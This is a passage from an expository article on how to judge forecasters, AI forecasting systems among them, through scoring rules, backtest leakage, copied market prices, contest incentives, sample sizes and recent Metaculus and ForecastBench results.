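| Unconditional | 1.42 | 0.57 | 3.03 | 1.48 |
| Extremist | 5.90 | 2.05 | 1.88 | 0.79 |

The extremist is by far the worst overall and the best on the extreme outcomes. Selecting cases by their outcome makes a proper rule improper, because it gives some outcomes more weight than others. If frosty nights count with weight $a$ and mild nights with weight $b$, a forecaster who believes $q$ minimises her expected Brier loss by reporting

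$$\frac{aq}{aq+b(1-q)}.$$

Suppose the local paper checks her forecast after 90% of frosty nights and 10% of mild ones. When she believes the chance of frost is 10%, her best report is 50%. If the paper checks only the frosty nights, her best report is 100% whatever she believes.

The problem is worst when outcomes are hard to predict. As Lerch and colleagues increased the perfect forecaster's knowledge in the simulation, she eventually won on the extreme cases too. Evaluators can avoid the dilemma by selecting cases according to the forecast, as a calibration table does when it groups nights by what the forecaster reported. They can also use a proper rule that emphasises extremes. One is a ranked probability score that counts only thresholds above 1.64 but scores every occasion, including those that turn out mild. The perfect forecaster scores 0.018 under this rule, the unconditional one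 0.019 and the extremist 0.575. In further simulations, though, tests based on weighted rules were generally no better at distinguishing forecasters than tests based on the ordinary logarithmic loss.

Scoring only the questions that have resolved has a similar effect. Suppose 100 questions each ask whether an event will happen within three years, and each event has a 30% chance of happening, spread evenly over that period. After one year, about 10 questions have resolved, all of them "yes", because no question can resolve "no" before the deadline. On those 10, a forecaster who said 30% has an average loss of 0.49, and one who said 90% has an average loss of 0.01. Once all 100 have resolved, the average loss is 0.21 for the forecaster who said 30% and 0.57 for the one who said 90%.

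Questions that researchers write afterwards from news reports are biased towards things that happened, because newspapers mostly report those. They also miss things that ended. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a company that closes early in 2025. In 2024, someone could reasonably have asked a forecaster about the company's revenue later in 2025, and the right answer would have been zero, but nobody reading the news afterwards is likely to write that question.

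### Outcomes known too early

The surest way to ensure that a forecaster doesn't know an outcome is to ask before it happens. Waiting for the outcome takes months or years, so researchers who test AI models often run backtests. They choose a past date, try to restrict the model to information from before it, and ask about later events whose outcomes the researchers already know.

In a backtest, the choice of questions can reveal the answers, a problem Paleka and colleagues call logical leakage. In 2021, a forecaster might have wondered whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. If a model gets the same question in 2025 and can tell that it has already been resolved, it can infer that the answer is "no", because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. Keeping only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test prevents this.

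Their audit of earlier benchmarks, published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, found that researchers had often not done so. A dataset by Halawi and colleagues contained questions that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024, including some with distant deadlines, such as whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. At least 3.8% of its questions needed no forecasting because their early resolution implied the answer. The same was true of at least 10% of the questions in a dataset by Tao and colleagues.

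A third dataset, by Dai and colleagues, consisted of questions that a language model had written from news articles. Paleka and colleagues trained a small model from 2021 on these questions, without giving it any documents to consult. It answered over 80% of the yes-or-no questions correctly, when always giving the same answer would have scored 50%. On questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold, the same method reached only 55% and 59%. The wording of the news questions probably explains much of the gap. One asks whether someone will find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit in early November 2024, which hardly anyone would ask unless it had happened. The audit shows that these shortcuts exist, but not that the models in the original studies used them. Paleka and colleagues say they have no proof that published results would have been worse without the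 shortcuts.

Search engines are another source of leaks. A page may change while keeping its original date, or carry a sidebar with today's headlines. Search rankings also reflect later events. A search for "wuhan" restricted to dates before December 2018 prominently shows the city's virology institute, which became famous only during the COVID-19 pandemic. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) measured the problem on nearly 400 resolved questions. Google's date filter let through at least one page with major information from after the cutoff date for 71% of the questions, and for 41% a page gave the answer outright. DuckDuckGo's figures were 81% and 55%. A model's Brier loss was 0.24 when it read leak-free documents and 0.10 when it read strongly leaking ones.

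Researchers can filter the results again. *OracleProto* (2026), a framework for backtests, sampled 10,000 search results that had passed its filter and used a language model to check them, which labelled 137 (1.37%) as leaks. Human reviewers confirmed all 137 and found no leaks in 1,000 of the others. They could still have found none if about 0.3% of the others were leaks, so the true rate could be somewhat higher than 1.37%. Even at 1.37%, if a model reads 50 results for each question and leaks occur independently, about half of the questions will have at least one leak.

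Even without search, a model may have learned the outcome in training. Developers publish a knowledge cutoff, the date when a model's training data supposedly ends, but it is meant to tell users when answers become unreliable, and later rounds of training can add newer information. Paleka and colleagues asked a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 about a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi that year. It responded that it had no information about one. When they told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. In October the press had already discussed a possible meeting, so the date may have been a guess. A safer cutoff to assume is the model's release date, provided that nobody has since added news to its standing instructions.

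### Measuring leakage

A model that has memorised no outcomes can still fail a common check for leakage. The check compares the model's scores on questions that resolved before and after its cutoff, and treats a better score on the earlier questions as a sign of memorisation. Zhang and Stadie (2026) show this in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*. They scored five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so that none could have memorised the answers, and split the questions into an earlier and a later half. Four of the five did significantly better on the earlier half, where their advantage over the human crowd was up to 0.061 larger. A model's training data is more informative about the months close to its cutoff and goes out of date afterwards, so its scores can fall over time without any leakage.

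Scores alone can't separate this effect from leakage. Let $m$ be a model's average Brier loss on questions from before the cutoff, and $m_0$ the loss it would have had using only legitimate information. The inflation is

$$B=m_0-m.$$

The backtest gives $m$, but any value of $m_0$ between $m$ and 1 fits the same data. If $m$ is 0.10, the inflation could be anything from 0 to 0.90, and adding questions to the backtest doesn't narrow that range. In causal inference terms, $B$ is not identified.

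Even a small leak can improve a model's score substantially. Zhang and Stadie suppose that a leak moves the forecast a fraction $w$ of the way from the honest report to the outcome. This multiplies the error by $1-w$ and the Brier loss by $(1-w)^2$, so the model avoids a share $w(2-w)$ of its honest loss. If the honest report was 30% and the event happened, a leak with $w = 0.5$ moves the report to 65% and cuts the loss from 0.49 to 0.12, which is three quarters of what full recall would have saved. For a given $w$ this share is the same on every question, so leakage helps most where the honest loss is largest, on questions with surprising answers.

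To estimate $B$, an evaluator needs a reference from outside the backtest, which can be either a precisely known cutoff or a second, clean model that had no access to the outcomes. If performance without leakage changes smoothly over time while memorisation stops at the cutoff, a sudden jump in the loss there measures the leakage near that date. To see how the second model helps, suppose the suspect model's loss rises from 0.10 before the cutoff to 0.16 after it, while the clean model's rises from 0.14 to 0.17 on the same questions. The clean model's rise of 0.03 estimates the effect of stale knowledge, which leaves 0.03 for leakage and gives the suspect model an adjusted loss of 0.13 before the cutoff. This works only if both models' performance without leakage would have changed by the same amount. If the clean model is too weak to benefit from recent knowledge, the evaluator will overestimate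 the leakage.

Zhang and Stadie tested the methods on leaks they had planted. They trained two copies of a model on the same text, including invented news articles about 988 forecasting questions, except that only one copy's articles gave the outcomes. Training on the outcomes did not improve that copy's forecasts on questions whose articles it had not seen, but it lowered Brier loss by up to 0.063 on questions whose articles it had seen 64 times. The jump at the artificial cutoff correctly revealed the leak, but at 0.052 it was about twice the average inflation per question. Most of the planted outcomes were "no", and the copy had learned to lean towards "no", which made its forecasts after the cutoff worse and widened the gap.

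The method found one significant jump in current models, of 0.078, at the December 2025 cutoff of GPT-5.5. This came from a comparison with archived live forecasts by two related models. A comparison with models from other companies gave a jump of 0.034, which was not significant. Three other leading models showed no significant jumps at their own cutoffs, but the tests could reliably detect only jumps of at least roughly 0.05 to 0.11, so smaller leaks may exist.

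Live tests need no such adjustments, though a model can still copy human forecasts. According to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), most claims that AI systems match the best human forecasters rest on backtest results that nobody has reliably reproduced on large sets of live questions. As of May 2026, Metaculus's professional forecasters still beat individual AI systems.

### When verification is missing or costly

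Some outcomes arrive too late to be useful. An agency that hires forecasters this year can't wait until 2030 to learn whether people have reached Mars. Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*, replace the outcome with a proxy, an estimate $\hat\theta$ of the event's probability $\theta$. If the proxy is unbiased, so that it equals $\theta$ on average, the expected squared distance between the report $p$ and the proxy is

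$$(p-\theta)^2+\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta).$$

As with the ordinary Brier loss, the best report is therefore $\theta$, even if the proxy is never exactly right.

The proxy was the crowd's average forecast, pushed towards 0 or 1. An average of 70%, for example, became about 84%. The adjustment makes sense when people have separate pieces of evidence. Suppose a coin is equally likely to be one that lands heads 80% of the time or one that does so 20% of the time, and two people each privately see a different toss come up heads. Each should forecast a 68% chance of heads on the next toss, but someone who knew of both tosses would forecast 76%.

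They tested the proxy on 98 questions from the Good Judgment Project, a large geopolitical forecasting tournament, by using 30 questions at a time to pick the better of two forecasters. They estimated that true outcomes identified the better one 82% of the time and the proxy 73% of the time. With fewer than five questions, the proxy did slightly better, presumably because single outcomes are noisy. *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2019) contrasts this method with surrogate scoring, which can also work without real outcomes. Surrogate scoring uses other people's forecasts to build a noisy yes-or-no substitute for the outcome, then estimates the substitute's error rates and corrects for them.

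A crowd-based proxy fails when the crowd shares a mistake. If the proxy is 90% for events that happen half the time, a forecaster who correctly says 50% gets a loss of 0.16, while one who repeats the proxy gets a loss of zero. Kong and Schoenebeck (2018), in *Eliciting Expertise without Verification*, give the example of asking which US state is closest to Africa. Most people guess Florida, so an expert who knows it is Maine may also say Florida if her pay depends on agreement. Their solution assumes that experts know what less expert people believe. Participants give their own answer and can also predict the answers of less expert people, which lets the scheme pay more for rarer knowledge.

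Sometimes an evaluator can check the truth but doesn't have the resources to check everyone. *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification* (Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat, 2026) describes a home exam in which students report their own scores, between 0 and 1, and want the highest grade they can get. The teacher can retest some of them. In the paper's mechanism, anyone who reports less than a cutoff, say 0.6, gets 0.6 without a retest. If the lowest possible grade is 0, a student who reports 0.9 is retested with probability one third, and she gets 0 if the retest shows she lied. Otherwise she keeps her 0.9. A liar therefore expects two thirds of 0.9, or 0.6, which she could have had without lying.

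The drawback is that weak students get grades that are too high. Raising the cutoff means fewer retests but more inflation, and Meir and colleagues prove that no other mechanism meeting their conditions offers a better trade-off. If scores are distributed as they are on the SAT, a US college admission test, retesting 20% of students keeps the average inflation below 5% of the grade.

The proof assumes that a retest reveals a student's ability exactly. A forecaster's loss on a few questions is a noisy reading of her expected loss, and an honest forecaster with bad luck would look like a liar. For noisy checks Meir and colleagues build a proper scoring rule into the mechanism. Someone who reports $r$ faces a check with probability $r$. She gets $r+\tfrac14$ if nobody checks her, and $2s-\tfrac34$ if a check gives the score $s$. If her true expected score is $t$, her expected grade is

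$$\tfrac14+t^2-(t-r)^2,$$

which is highest when she reports $r=t$. The noise averages out, but the mechanism requires more checks and allows grades as low as −0.75. It also assumes that people know their own expected scores. Even then, the "competence" that they report is an expected score on the task the evaluator checks, which may not carry over to other tasks.

### The reasons behind a correct forecast

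Even a perfect verifier, which settled what happened on every question without errors, selection or leaks, wouldn't record why a forecast was right or whether the forecast had affected the outcome. Lerch and colleagues begin their paper with a 1607 epigram by John Owen, in which people call Ancus wise because his bad plan turned out well, and would call even Cato a fool if his careful plan turned out badly.

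Two forecasters may both give a 90% chance of frost, one after studying the pressure charts and the other by repeating what she heard on television. Both forecasts are scored against the same airport reading. If it shows frost, each forecaster gets a Brier loss of 0.01, and their losses will remain equal for as long as their forecasts agree.

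## From a good score to competence: what else must hold

The two forecasters' results would differ only on a night when the television station dropped its weather report. Only the one who reads the charts could then give a useful probability of frost. She has competence, meaning a stable ability to forecast well from her own use of evidence over a stated range of questions and conditions.

A stopped clock is the standard example of being right without any such ability. If its hands point to three, anyone who looks at three o'clock will read the correct time. An inspector who checked it only at three would give it a perfect record, however many checks they made, but a single check at ten past would show the error.

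The philosopher Ernest Sosa illustrated the underlying distinction with an archer in *A Virtue Epistemology* (2007). A shot is accurate if it hits the target, adroit if it shows the archer's skill, and apt if it hits because of that skill. Suppose a gust blows a well-aimed arrow off course and a second gust blows it back. The shot is accurate and adroit, but not apt, because it hit the target because of the wind. Forecasts can succeed in the same way. Suppose a forecaster gives a 90% chance that a road will freeze because the charts show a cold front due at midnight. The front stalls, but the sky clears unexpectedly and the road freezes anyway. Her loss is 0.01 and her reasoning was good, but her reasoning doesn't explain why the forecast succeeded.

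A score records only accuracy. It supports a claim about ability to the extent that other explanations of the accuracy fail, so the inference from a good score to competence needs four premises:

1. The score is not due to chance.
2. Nobody singled the forecaster out because of her luck, and she did not gamble for rank.
3. The information in the forecasts is her own.
4. The ability carries over to other topics, horizons and conditions.

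All four take for granted that no outcomes leaked to her beforehand.

### How many questions it takes

Suppose two forecasters answer the same $n$ questions. On each question, subtract the first forecaster's Brier loss from the second's. Let $d$ be the average of these differences and $s$ their standard deviation, which measures how much they vary from question to question. If the questions are independent, a 95% confidence interval for the first forecaster's true advantage is

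$$d \pm 1.96\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n},$$

and it excludes zero when

$$n > \left(\frac{1.96\,s}{d}\right)^2.$$

With an advantage of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.15, the formula gives $(1.96 \times 15)^2$, or about 860 questions. Two forecasters would show a standard deviation of 0.15 if their reports differed by 15 percentage points on events with a 50% chance of happening.

That figure assumes that the observed average equals the true advantage. In half of all samples the average will fall short of it, and with 860 questions the interval will then include zero. An evaluator who wants an 80% chance of detecting the advantage, which statisticians call 80% power, must replace 1.96 with $1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80$. She then needs about 1,760 questions. With fewer, the better forecaster may even trail:

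| Questions | Chance that the interval shows the better forecaster ahead | Chance that the better forecaster has the higher loss |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7% | 32% |
| 100 | 10% | 25% |
| 300 | 21% | 12% |
| 860 | 50% | 3% |
| 1,760 | 80% | 0.3% |

Few forecasting contests are long enough to detect a small difference in skill. Early in 2026, Metaculus compared ten professional forecasters (the "Pros") with a team of leading AI bots on 99 questions. On its scale, where higher is better, the bots averaged 1.25 points a question less than the Pros, and the 95% interval for the bots' score minus the Pros' was −4.87 to 2.37. That interval implies a standard deviation of about 18 points in the difference per question, so detecting a true gap of 1.25 points with 80% power would take about 1,650 independent questions. In a tournament a year earlier, the gap was 20 points, and 93 questions were more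 than enough to detect it. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a gap of only 0.26 points in the Pros' favour. If the spread was still about 18 points, detecting a true gap of that size with the same power would take roughly 38,000 questions.

These numbers are for independent questions, but real questions often depend on the same events. If questions come in groups of $m$ and the differences in loss within a group have correlation $\rho$, the required number is multiplied by $1+(m-1)\rho$. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.2, that factor is 2.8, so the 1,760 questions become about 4,900.

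A weak correlation among all the questions is worse. If every pair has a correlation of 0.01, the standard error of the average never falls below $0.15 \times \sqrt{0.01} = 0.015$, however many questions the evaluator adds, and that is larger than the advantage of 0.01 she is looking for. A war or a pandemic can create correlations among nearly all the questions people forecast in one season, so in practice she needs more seasons rather than more questions about the same one.

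### Winners among many entrants

If 1,000 people each guess ten flips of a fair coin, any one of them has a chance of 1 in 1,024 of getting all ten right. The chance that at least one of them does is

$$1-\left(1-\tfrac{1}{1024}\right)^{1000}\approx 0.62.$$

Ten correct guesses would be good evidence of a trick coin or a hidden signal if the guesser had been named in advance, but they are close to what chance predicts for the best of 1,000 guessers. Picking out the best performer has just as strong an effect with probability forecasts. Suppose 1,000 forecasters, all exactly as good as a common benchmark, answer 50 questions, and the difference between each forecaster's score and the benchmark's varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.15 per question. The best of them will appear to beat the benchmark by about 0.07 on average, seven times the real advantage in the earlier example.

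Trading records have the same problem. One of the developers behind Preseen, a forecasting company, turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. At fair odds, no betting strategy has more than a 1 in 55,000 chance of multiplying a stake that much, so the result would be remarkable for a trader picked in advance. But people heard about this trader because the return was so large, the sixth-best in Kalshi's history. If a million traders sought such a return by making the boldest possible bets at fair odds, about 18 would achieve it. Whether skill or selection better explains this case depends on how many traders took comparable risks and how many separate bets produced the gain.

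The usual remedy is to choose forecasters on one set of questions and judge them on another. Metaculus built its bot team from the bots with the best results on questions the Pros had not answered, then compared the team with the Pros on the 99 questions both had answered. Any luck that helped a bot get onto the team therefore could not help it in the comparison.

An evaluator without a fresh set can correct for the number of candidates. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, does this for ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI). Half of the benchmark's questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and entrants see a recent market price for each of these. Dominus tested 527 entries against the market. After a correction that holds the expected share of false discoveries to 5%, 442 were significantly worse than the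 price and none was significantly better.

Without the correction, two entries stood out, an AI system called Cassi and the median forecast of 39 superforecasters (a title the Good Judgment Project first gave to the top 2% of its forecasters). Chance alone would produce about two results this good among the roughly 90 entries that were not clearly worse than the market. Dominus argues that both deserve an uncorrected test anyway, because other people had named them before the analysis began. This argument is fair for the superforecasters, whose reputation came from other questions, but less convincing for Cassi. FRI had singled Cassi out for its high rank on the same leaderboard, so any luck it had on those questions had already helped to select it.

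### Prizes for the top score

Contestants can also make their results more variable on purpose. Paleka and colleagues imagine a forecaster in 2023 who must answer many questions about American politics in 2025 and considers the 2024 presidential election a toss-up. Suppose each question has a 90% chance of "yes" if the Republican wins and a 10% chance if the Democrat does. An honest forecaster reports 50% and has a Brier loss of 0.25 on every question, whoever wins.

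A gambler who answers as if the Republican had already won reports 90% throughout. Her expected average loss is 0.09 if the Republican wins and 0.73 if not. Overall, she expects a loss of 0.41, so the gamble is bad under a proper scoring rule. But suppose only the forecaster with the lowest loss wins a prize, and she has 20 honest rivals. With enough questions, gambling gives her nearly a one-half chance of winning, compared with 1 in 21 if she reports honestly.

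This can distort a leaderboard even if nobody intends it. If an evaluator tests many AI models with different political biases, the models whose bias matches the election result will rank highest. Paleka and colleagues don't claim that current models gamble in this way, since the models' answers are often inconsistent with one another. They recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods with different starting dates, so that one election can affect only one period. A gambler has a one in sixteen chance of calling four evenly matched elections correctly.

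Human contestants do gamble on purpose. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) quotes the winner of a 2017 college basketball forecasting contest, who built one model of the games and another of his competitors' likely entries, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five.

Suppose two forecasters compete for the better score on one event. One of them believes the event has an 80% chance and expects her rival to report 90%. If she reports 80%, she wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she reports 95%, she wins if it happens, which she thinks has an 80% chance. The higher report raises her expected Brier loss from 0.160 to 0.1825, but that loss no longer determines her reward.

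Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can make honesty strictly the best policy if the reports and outcomes completely determine the winner. Such a contest has finitely many possible results, while a forecaster has infinitely many probabilities to choose from, so some changes to her report make no difference to who wins. Their solution is a lottery whose odds depend on the scores. For a single event with $n$ forecasters, forecaster $i$ wins with probability

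$$\frac{1}{n}\left(1+\bar L_{-i}-L_i\right),$$

where $L_i$ is her Brier loss and $\bar L_{-i}$ is the average loss of the others. The probabilities add up to 1. She can't change the others' losses, so she maximises her chance of winning by minimising her own expected loss, which means reporting honestly. In the example with two forecasters, she wins with probability 50.5% if she reports 80% and 49.4% if she reports 95%.

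The lottery encourages honest reporting but picks the winner almost at random. A second version runs a separate lottery for each event and gives the prize to the forecaster who wins the most. Honest reporting remains the best policy if forecasters regard the events as independent, and the most accurate forecaster's chance of winning approaches 1 as the number of events grows, though slowly. A forecaster with an average advantage of 0.01 over a single rival would need about 16,400 independent events to win with 90% probability. If the prize went to the forecaster with the lower total loss and both reported honestly, about 370 events would be enough at the earlier standard deviation of 0.15.

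*Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (2024) shows that adding questions to an ordinary contest doesn't generally make forecasters report honestly. However many events there are, the best forecaster may be able to raise her chance of winning by reporting more moderate probabilities than she believes, which is the opposite of the basketball winner's problem. In a contest between two people, however, both will report approximately what they believe if each is sufficiently uncertain about the other's relative ability and about the outcomes.

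In *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021), Nuño Sempere and Alex Lawsen found that Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, used an improper scoring rule. They also found that Metaculus tournaments that awarded prizes only to the top few places gave forecasters a reason to distort their probabilities and withhold information.

A seemingly harmless detail can make a scoring rule improper. Suppose a platform averages each forecaster's daily Brier losses and closes a question as soon as the event happens. A question runs for at most two days, with a 20% chance of the event on each. The honest forecast on the first morning is 36%, but the report with the lowest expected loss is about 47%. The gap arises because early events count for more. The first day's forecast makes up the whole average if the event happens that day, but only half otherwise.

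### Borrowed forecasts

A forecaster who avoids all these tricks may still get a good score by copying someone else's forecasts. If she repeats a market price, she gets exactly the market's loss. If her copy is off by 5 percentage points in a random direction each time, her expected Brier loss rises by only 0.0025. Since a good market or crowd beats most individuals, even a careless copier can rank well above people who work from the evidence.

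AI models have many opportunities to copy human forecasts, because benchmark questions often come from public platforms where people have been posting forecasts and their reasons for months. Paleka and colleagues mention a question on whether an AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, on which people had been betting since May 2023. A model that matches the crowd on such a question may have read the crowd's forecast. Paleka and colleagues propose giving every entrant the crowd forecast and measuring how much the entrant improves on it.

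ForecastBench allows a version of this. On its index for market questions, the best possible score is 100. Dominus calculated that submitting the displayed market price unchanged would score 70.93. Superforecasters score about 75.6 and Cassi about 76.6, but 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries score 70.93 or lower. FRI also ran its own baseline models on identical questions with and without the price. Without the price they scored 51.5, barely above the 50 they would have scored by always forecasting 50%. With the price they scored 68.1, still lower than if they had simply copied it.

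We can therefore learn little from high scores in the second condition about what those models could work out from other evidence. This is even harder to judge for outside entrants, who don't publish what they showed their models. Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by superforecasters, pointed out that one model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices. Dominus warns that resemblance doesn't establish copying, and a very good independent forecaster would also agree closely with a good market. The superforecasters saw the prices too, and one wrote that a price of 36% was "about right".

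The displayed price is ten days old, so an entrant can beat it by copying a more recent one. The price on the day forecasts are due would have scored 72.26, so a model that looks it up can gain 1.3 points over the displayed price with no judgement of its own. Cassi and the superforecasters also scored higher than that, so copying alone doesn't account for their scores, though luck might account for part of the difference.

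Metaculus hid the Pros' forecasts from the bots in its tournament, so the bots couldn't copy those, but they could still have copied forecasts from other sites. In a survey of bot makers, *What AI forecasting strategy works best* found that bots that checked similar questions or markets tended to score higher. The correlation was 0.34 among 41 bots and was not significant after correcting for the number of strategies in the survey.

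The road department wants a forecast for its own roads, for which no market exists. A record built on copying market forecasts gives it no reason to expect a good one. A forecaster who knows when to trust a market and when to depart from it does have a useful skill.

### Other topics, horizons and conditions

Even people who forecast from their own evidence may be good at only one kind of question, and the mix of questions determines which skill a score rewards. Paleka and colleagues compare two forecasters on 50 questions about rare events, with a base rate of 5%, and 50 questions as uncertain as a coin toss. One forecaster predicts the rare-event questions perfectly but says 50% on the rest, for an average Brier loss of 0.125. The other knows only the base rate of the rare events but cuts the loss on the uncertain questions from 0.25 to 0.15, for an average of about 0.10. With 90 rare-event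 questions and 10 uncertain ones, the same abilities would produce losses of 0.025 and 0.058, reversing the ranking.

Real benchmarks cover topics unevenly. Paleka and colleagues reported in 2025 that over half of a set of 6,402 ForecastBench questions were about security and defence. Nearly all of those questions came from one database of armed conflicts and followed a few fixed templates. The researchers saw little evidence that success on the existing benchmarks would generalise.

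More evidence is now available, though most of it comes from closely related tests. FRI found that entrants' ranks on ForecastBench's market questions were fairly stable. Once entries were 50 days old, about 70% of those in the top quarter stayed there. There is also some evidence across benchmarks. An entry called cassi finished sixth among the 173 bots in Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament, and Preseen's two bots came second and fifth. Preseen also took third place in the spring Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and bots, but missed the top five in the summer Cup. The same few names recur more often than they would by luck alone, but these contests have similar questions and horizons, and the makers may change their systems between contests.

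Performance also varies with the form of the question. In the spring comparison with the Pros, the bot team trailed by 2.5 points per question on yes-or-no questions and by 5.0 on multiple-choice questions, but led by 3.5 on numerical ones. These samples are small, with only nine multiple-choice questions.

Conditional questions, such as how a particular election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash, are a bigger change. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that FRI tested AI systems on such questions about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The experts consulted for the article thought that AI systems were still behind the best human forecasters at this, and expected them to improve gradually. So skill at ordinary forecasting had not fully carried over to conditional questions, which decision makers often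 need answered.

Time horizons matter for people as well. Hindustan Times cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues in which superforecasters distinguished events that would happen from those that would not as reliably at 300 days as ordinary forecasters did at 60. People who forecast well at 300 days may not do so at ten years, and few long-range records exist because almost nobody has had time to build one. A claim of competence therefore has to state the time range its evidence covers, such as the next four months.

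### The summer 2026 Metaculus Cup

On September 5, 2026, an AI system won a seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Jeffrey Liang, a Texan working alone, had built it in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. It finished ahead of hundreds of entrants, including four startups that had together raised over $15 million. AI systems also took second and fifth place, and people took third and fourth. The questions covered topics such as the price of Brent crude oil and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak. Entrants earned more points the closer their forecasts were to the answer and the longer they stayed close.

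Hindustan Times gives neither the number of questions nor the winner's margin, and the weight of the result depends on both. If scores varied as much as they did in the comparison of Pros and bots, the 95% interval for one entrant's average lead over another would be about ±5 points per question with 50 questions and ±2.5 with 200. This estimate is rough because the two contests score forecasts slightly differently, but a narrow win could easily come from chance.

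Liang's bot also drew attention because it won, but it had fewer serious rivals than the entry list suggests. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that one of Metaculus's own bots finished 37th of 551 in the summer 2025 Cup. Only 51 of those entrants had answered more than 75% of the questions, and the bot was 37th among them too. In the autumn it ranked 23rd of 539 entrants and 23rd of the 42 regular participants. With a few dozen regulars there is less luck to correct for than with several hundred, though finishing ahead of the rest of the entry list is also less impressive.

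Prize money gave the bots no reason to gamble, because Metaculus (2026) lets them enter the Cup but doesn't pay them. The human entrants shared $5,000 in proportion to their points. Publicity may have given the bots a reason to gamble, since the winner gets far more of it than an entrant in tenth place.

Copying could explain a high finish but probably not the win. A bot that only repeated the Metaculus crowd's forecast could not have finished above it, so if that forecast would have ranked below first, the winning bot must have departed from it and been right, through information from elsewhere, good judgement or luck. To tell these apart, an evaluator would compare each of the bot's forecasts with the crowd's at the time the bot made it.

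The best evidence that Liang's bot has a stable ability comes from outside the Cup. When Hindustan Times reported the win, the bot was also leading a separate $50,000 Metaculus tournament for AI systems. A second good result on a different leaderboard is stronger evidence of ability than a larger lead on the first, as long as the questions don't overlap too much. Neither contest covers events years ahead, and the Cup's human entrants aren't necessarily the best in the world. When Metaculus compared bots with its Pros that summer, Wilson found that four of the ten Pros outscored every bot.

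Without the margin or the number of questions, the Cup is only weak evidence that Liang's bot forecasts better than the entrants just below it. It is stronger evidence about AI forecasters as a group. They took three of the top five places, and the Pros' lead over the best bots had shrunk from 20 points a question to about one within a year. One man beat well-funded companies in his spare time, which also fits this reading. If a bot's accuracy comes mostly from its underlying language model, many bots will be about equally good, and luck will play a large part in which one wins. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with Preseen, compares such tournaments to exhibition matches and does not conclude from them that AI systems are necessarily as good as human forecasters.

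### Competent forecasters with bad scores

A competent forecaster can score badly, just as Sosa's archer can shoot well and miss. With a true advantage of 0.01, the better of two forecasters has a one-in-four chance of trailing after 100 questions. A forecaster may also have a high loss because she answered harder questions than her rivals, or because her probabilities, like forecaster C's, separate the events well but are badly calibrated.

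Contest rules can hide ability too. ForecastBench fills in missing forecasts with 50%, so a forecaster who skips questions can look ignorant. Metaculus ranks bots by total score to reduce the influence of luck, but this penalises good bots that answer few questions. FutureSearch's bot finished 41st in the spring 2026 bot tournament after answering 51 of the 297 questions, although its average score would have placed it among the top five. Metaculus notes that this average might have been luck. But FutureSearch later placed fifth in the summer Cup, so dismissing it for its spring rank would have been too hasty.

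### How strong a long record is

A long record of good scores is still real evidence of ability if rivals answered the same questions and every forecast was filed before the outcome. We can say how strong that evidence is.

Compare two hypotheses: that a forecaster has a true advantage of 0.01 over her rival, and that she has none. If her observed advantage over $n$ independent questions is exactly 0.01, it is more probable under the first hypothesis by a factor of

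$$\exp\!\left(\frac{n\,d^2}{2s^2}\right),$$

with $d = 0.01$ and $s = 0.15$ as before. For 50 questions the factor is 1.1, for 860 it is about 7, and for 1,760 it is about 50. An evaluator who initially gave the advantage a 10% chance should raise that to 11% after 50 questions, 43% after 860 and 85% after 1,760. Larger advantages show up much sooner, because the exponent grows with the square of $d$. An advantage of 0.03 over 200 questions is worth slightly more than one of 0.01 over 1,760.

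The superforecasters' record on ForecastBench meets several of the premises at once. Other tournaments had already identified them as good forecasters. In July 2024 they forecast questions from markets. On the 57 questions that had resolved by August 2026, their median forecast had a Brier loss of 0.083, compared with 0.100 for the market price on the day the forecasts were due. They had seen only an older price, so copying it would not have produced that result. The 95% interval for their advantage runs from 0.002 to 0.035, so its size is very uncertain. The forecast was also the median of 39 people, so this result doesn't show how good any one of them is.

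Even a long record can't show by itself whose information it contains. If one forecaster works out her probabilities from the evidence and another copies them from her, both records are equally probable at any length, so the factor above stays at 1. To tell the copier from the original, we have to change the conditions, for example by withholding the market price. Without it, FRI's baseline models lost nearly all of their advantage over always saying 50%. The calculation above also assumes that forecasters don't adapt their reports to the test, and someone who knows nothing can pass some tests by doing so.

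## Forecasters who know nothing and still pass tests

Economists and statisticians have studied this problem as a game between a tester and a forecaster. The tester announces a rule for deciding, from the forecasts and the outcomes, whether the forecaster passes. The forecaster, who knows the rule, then makes his forecasts. He may be an expert who knows the right probabilities and reports them, or he may know nothing and only want to pass. A useful test would almost always pass the expert and leave the ignorant forecaster with a real risk of failing.

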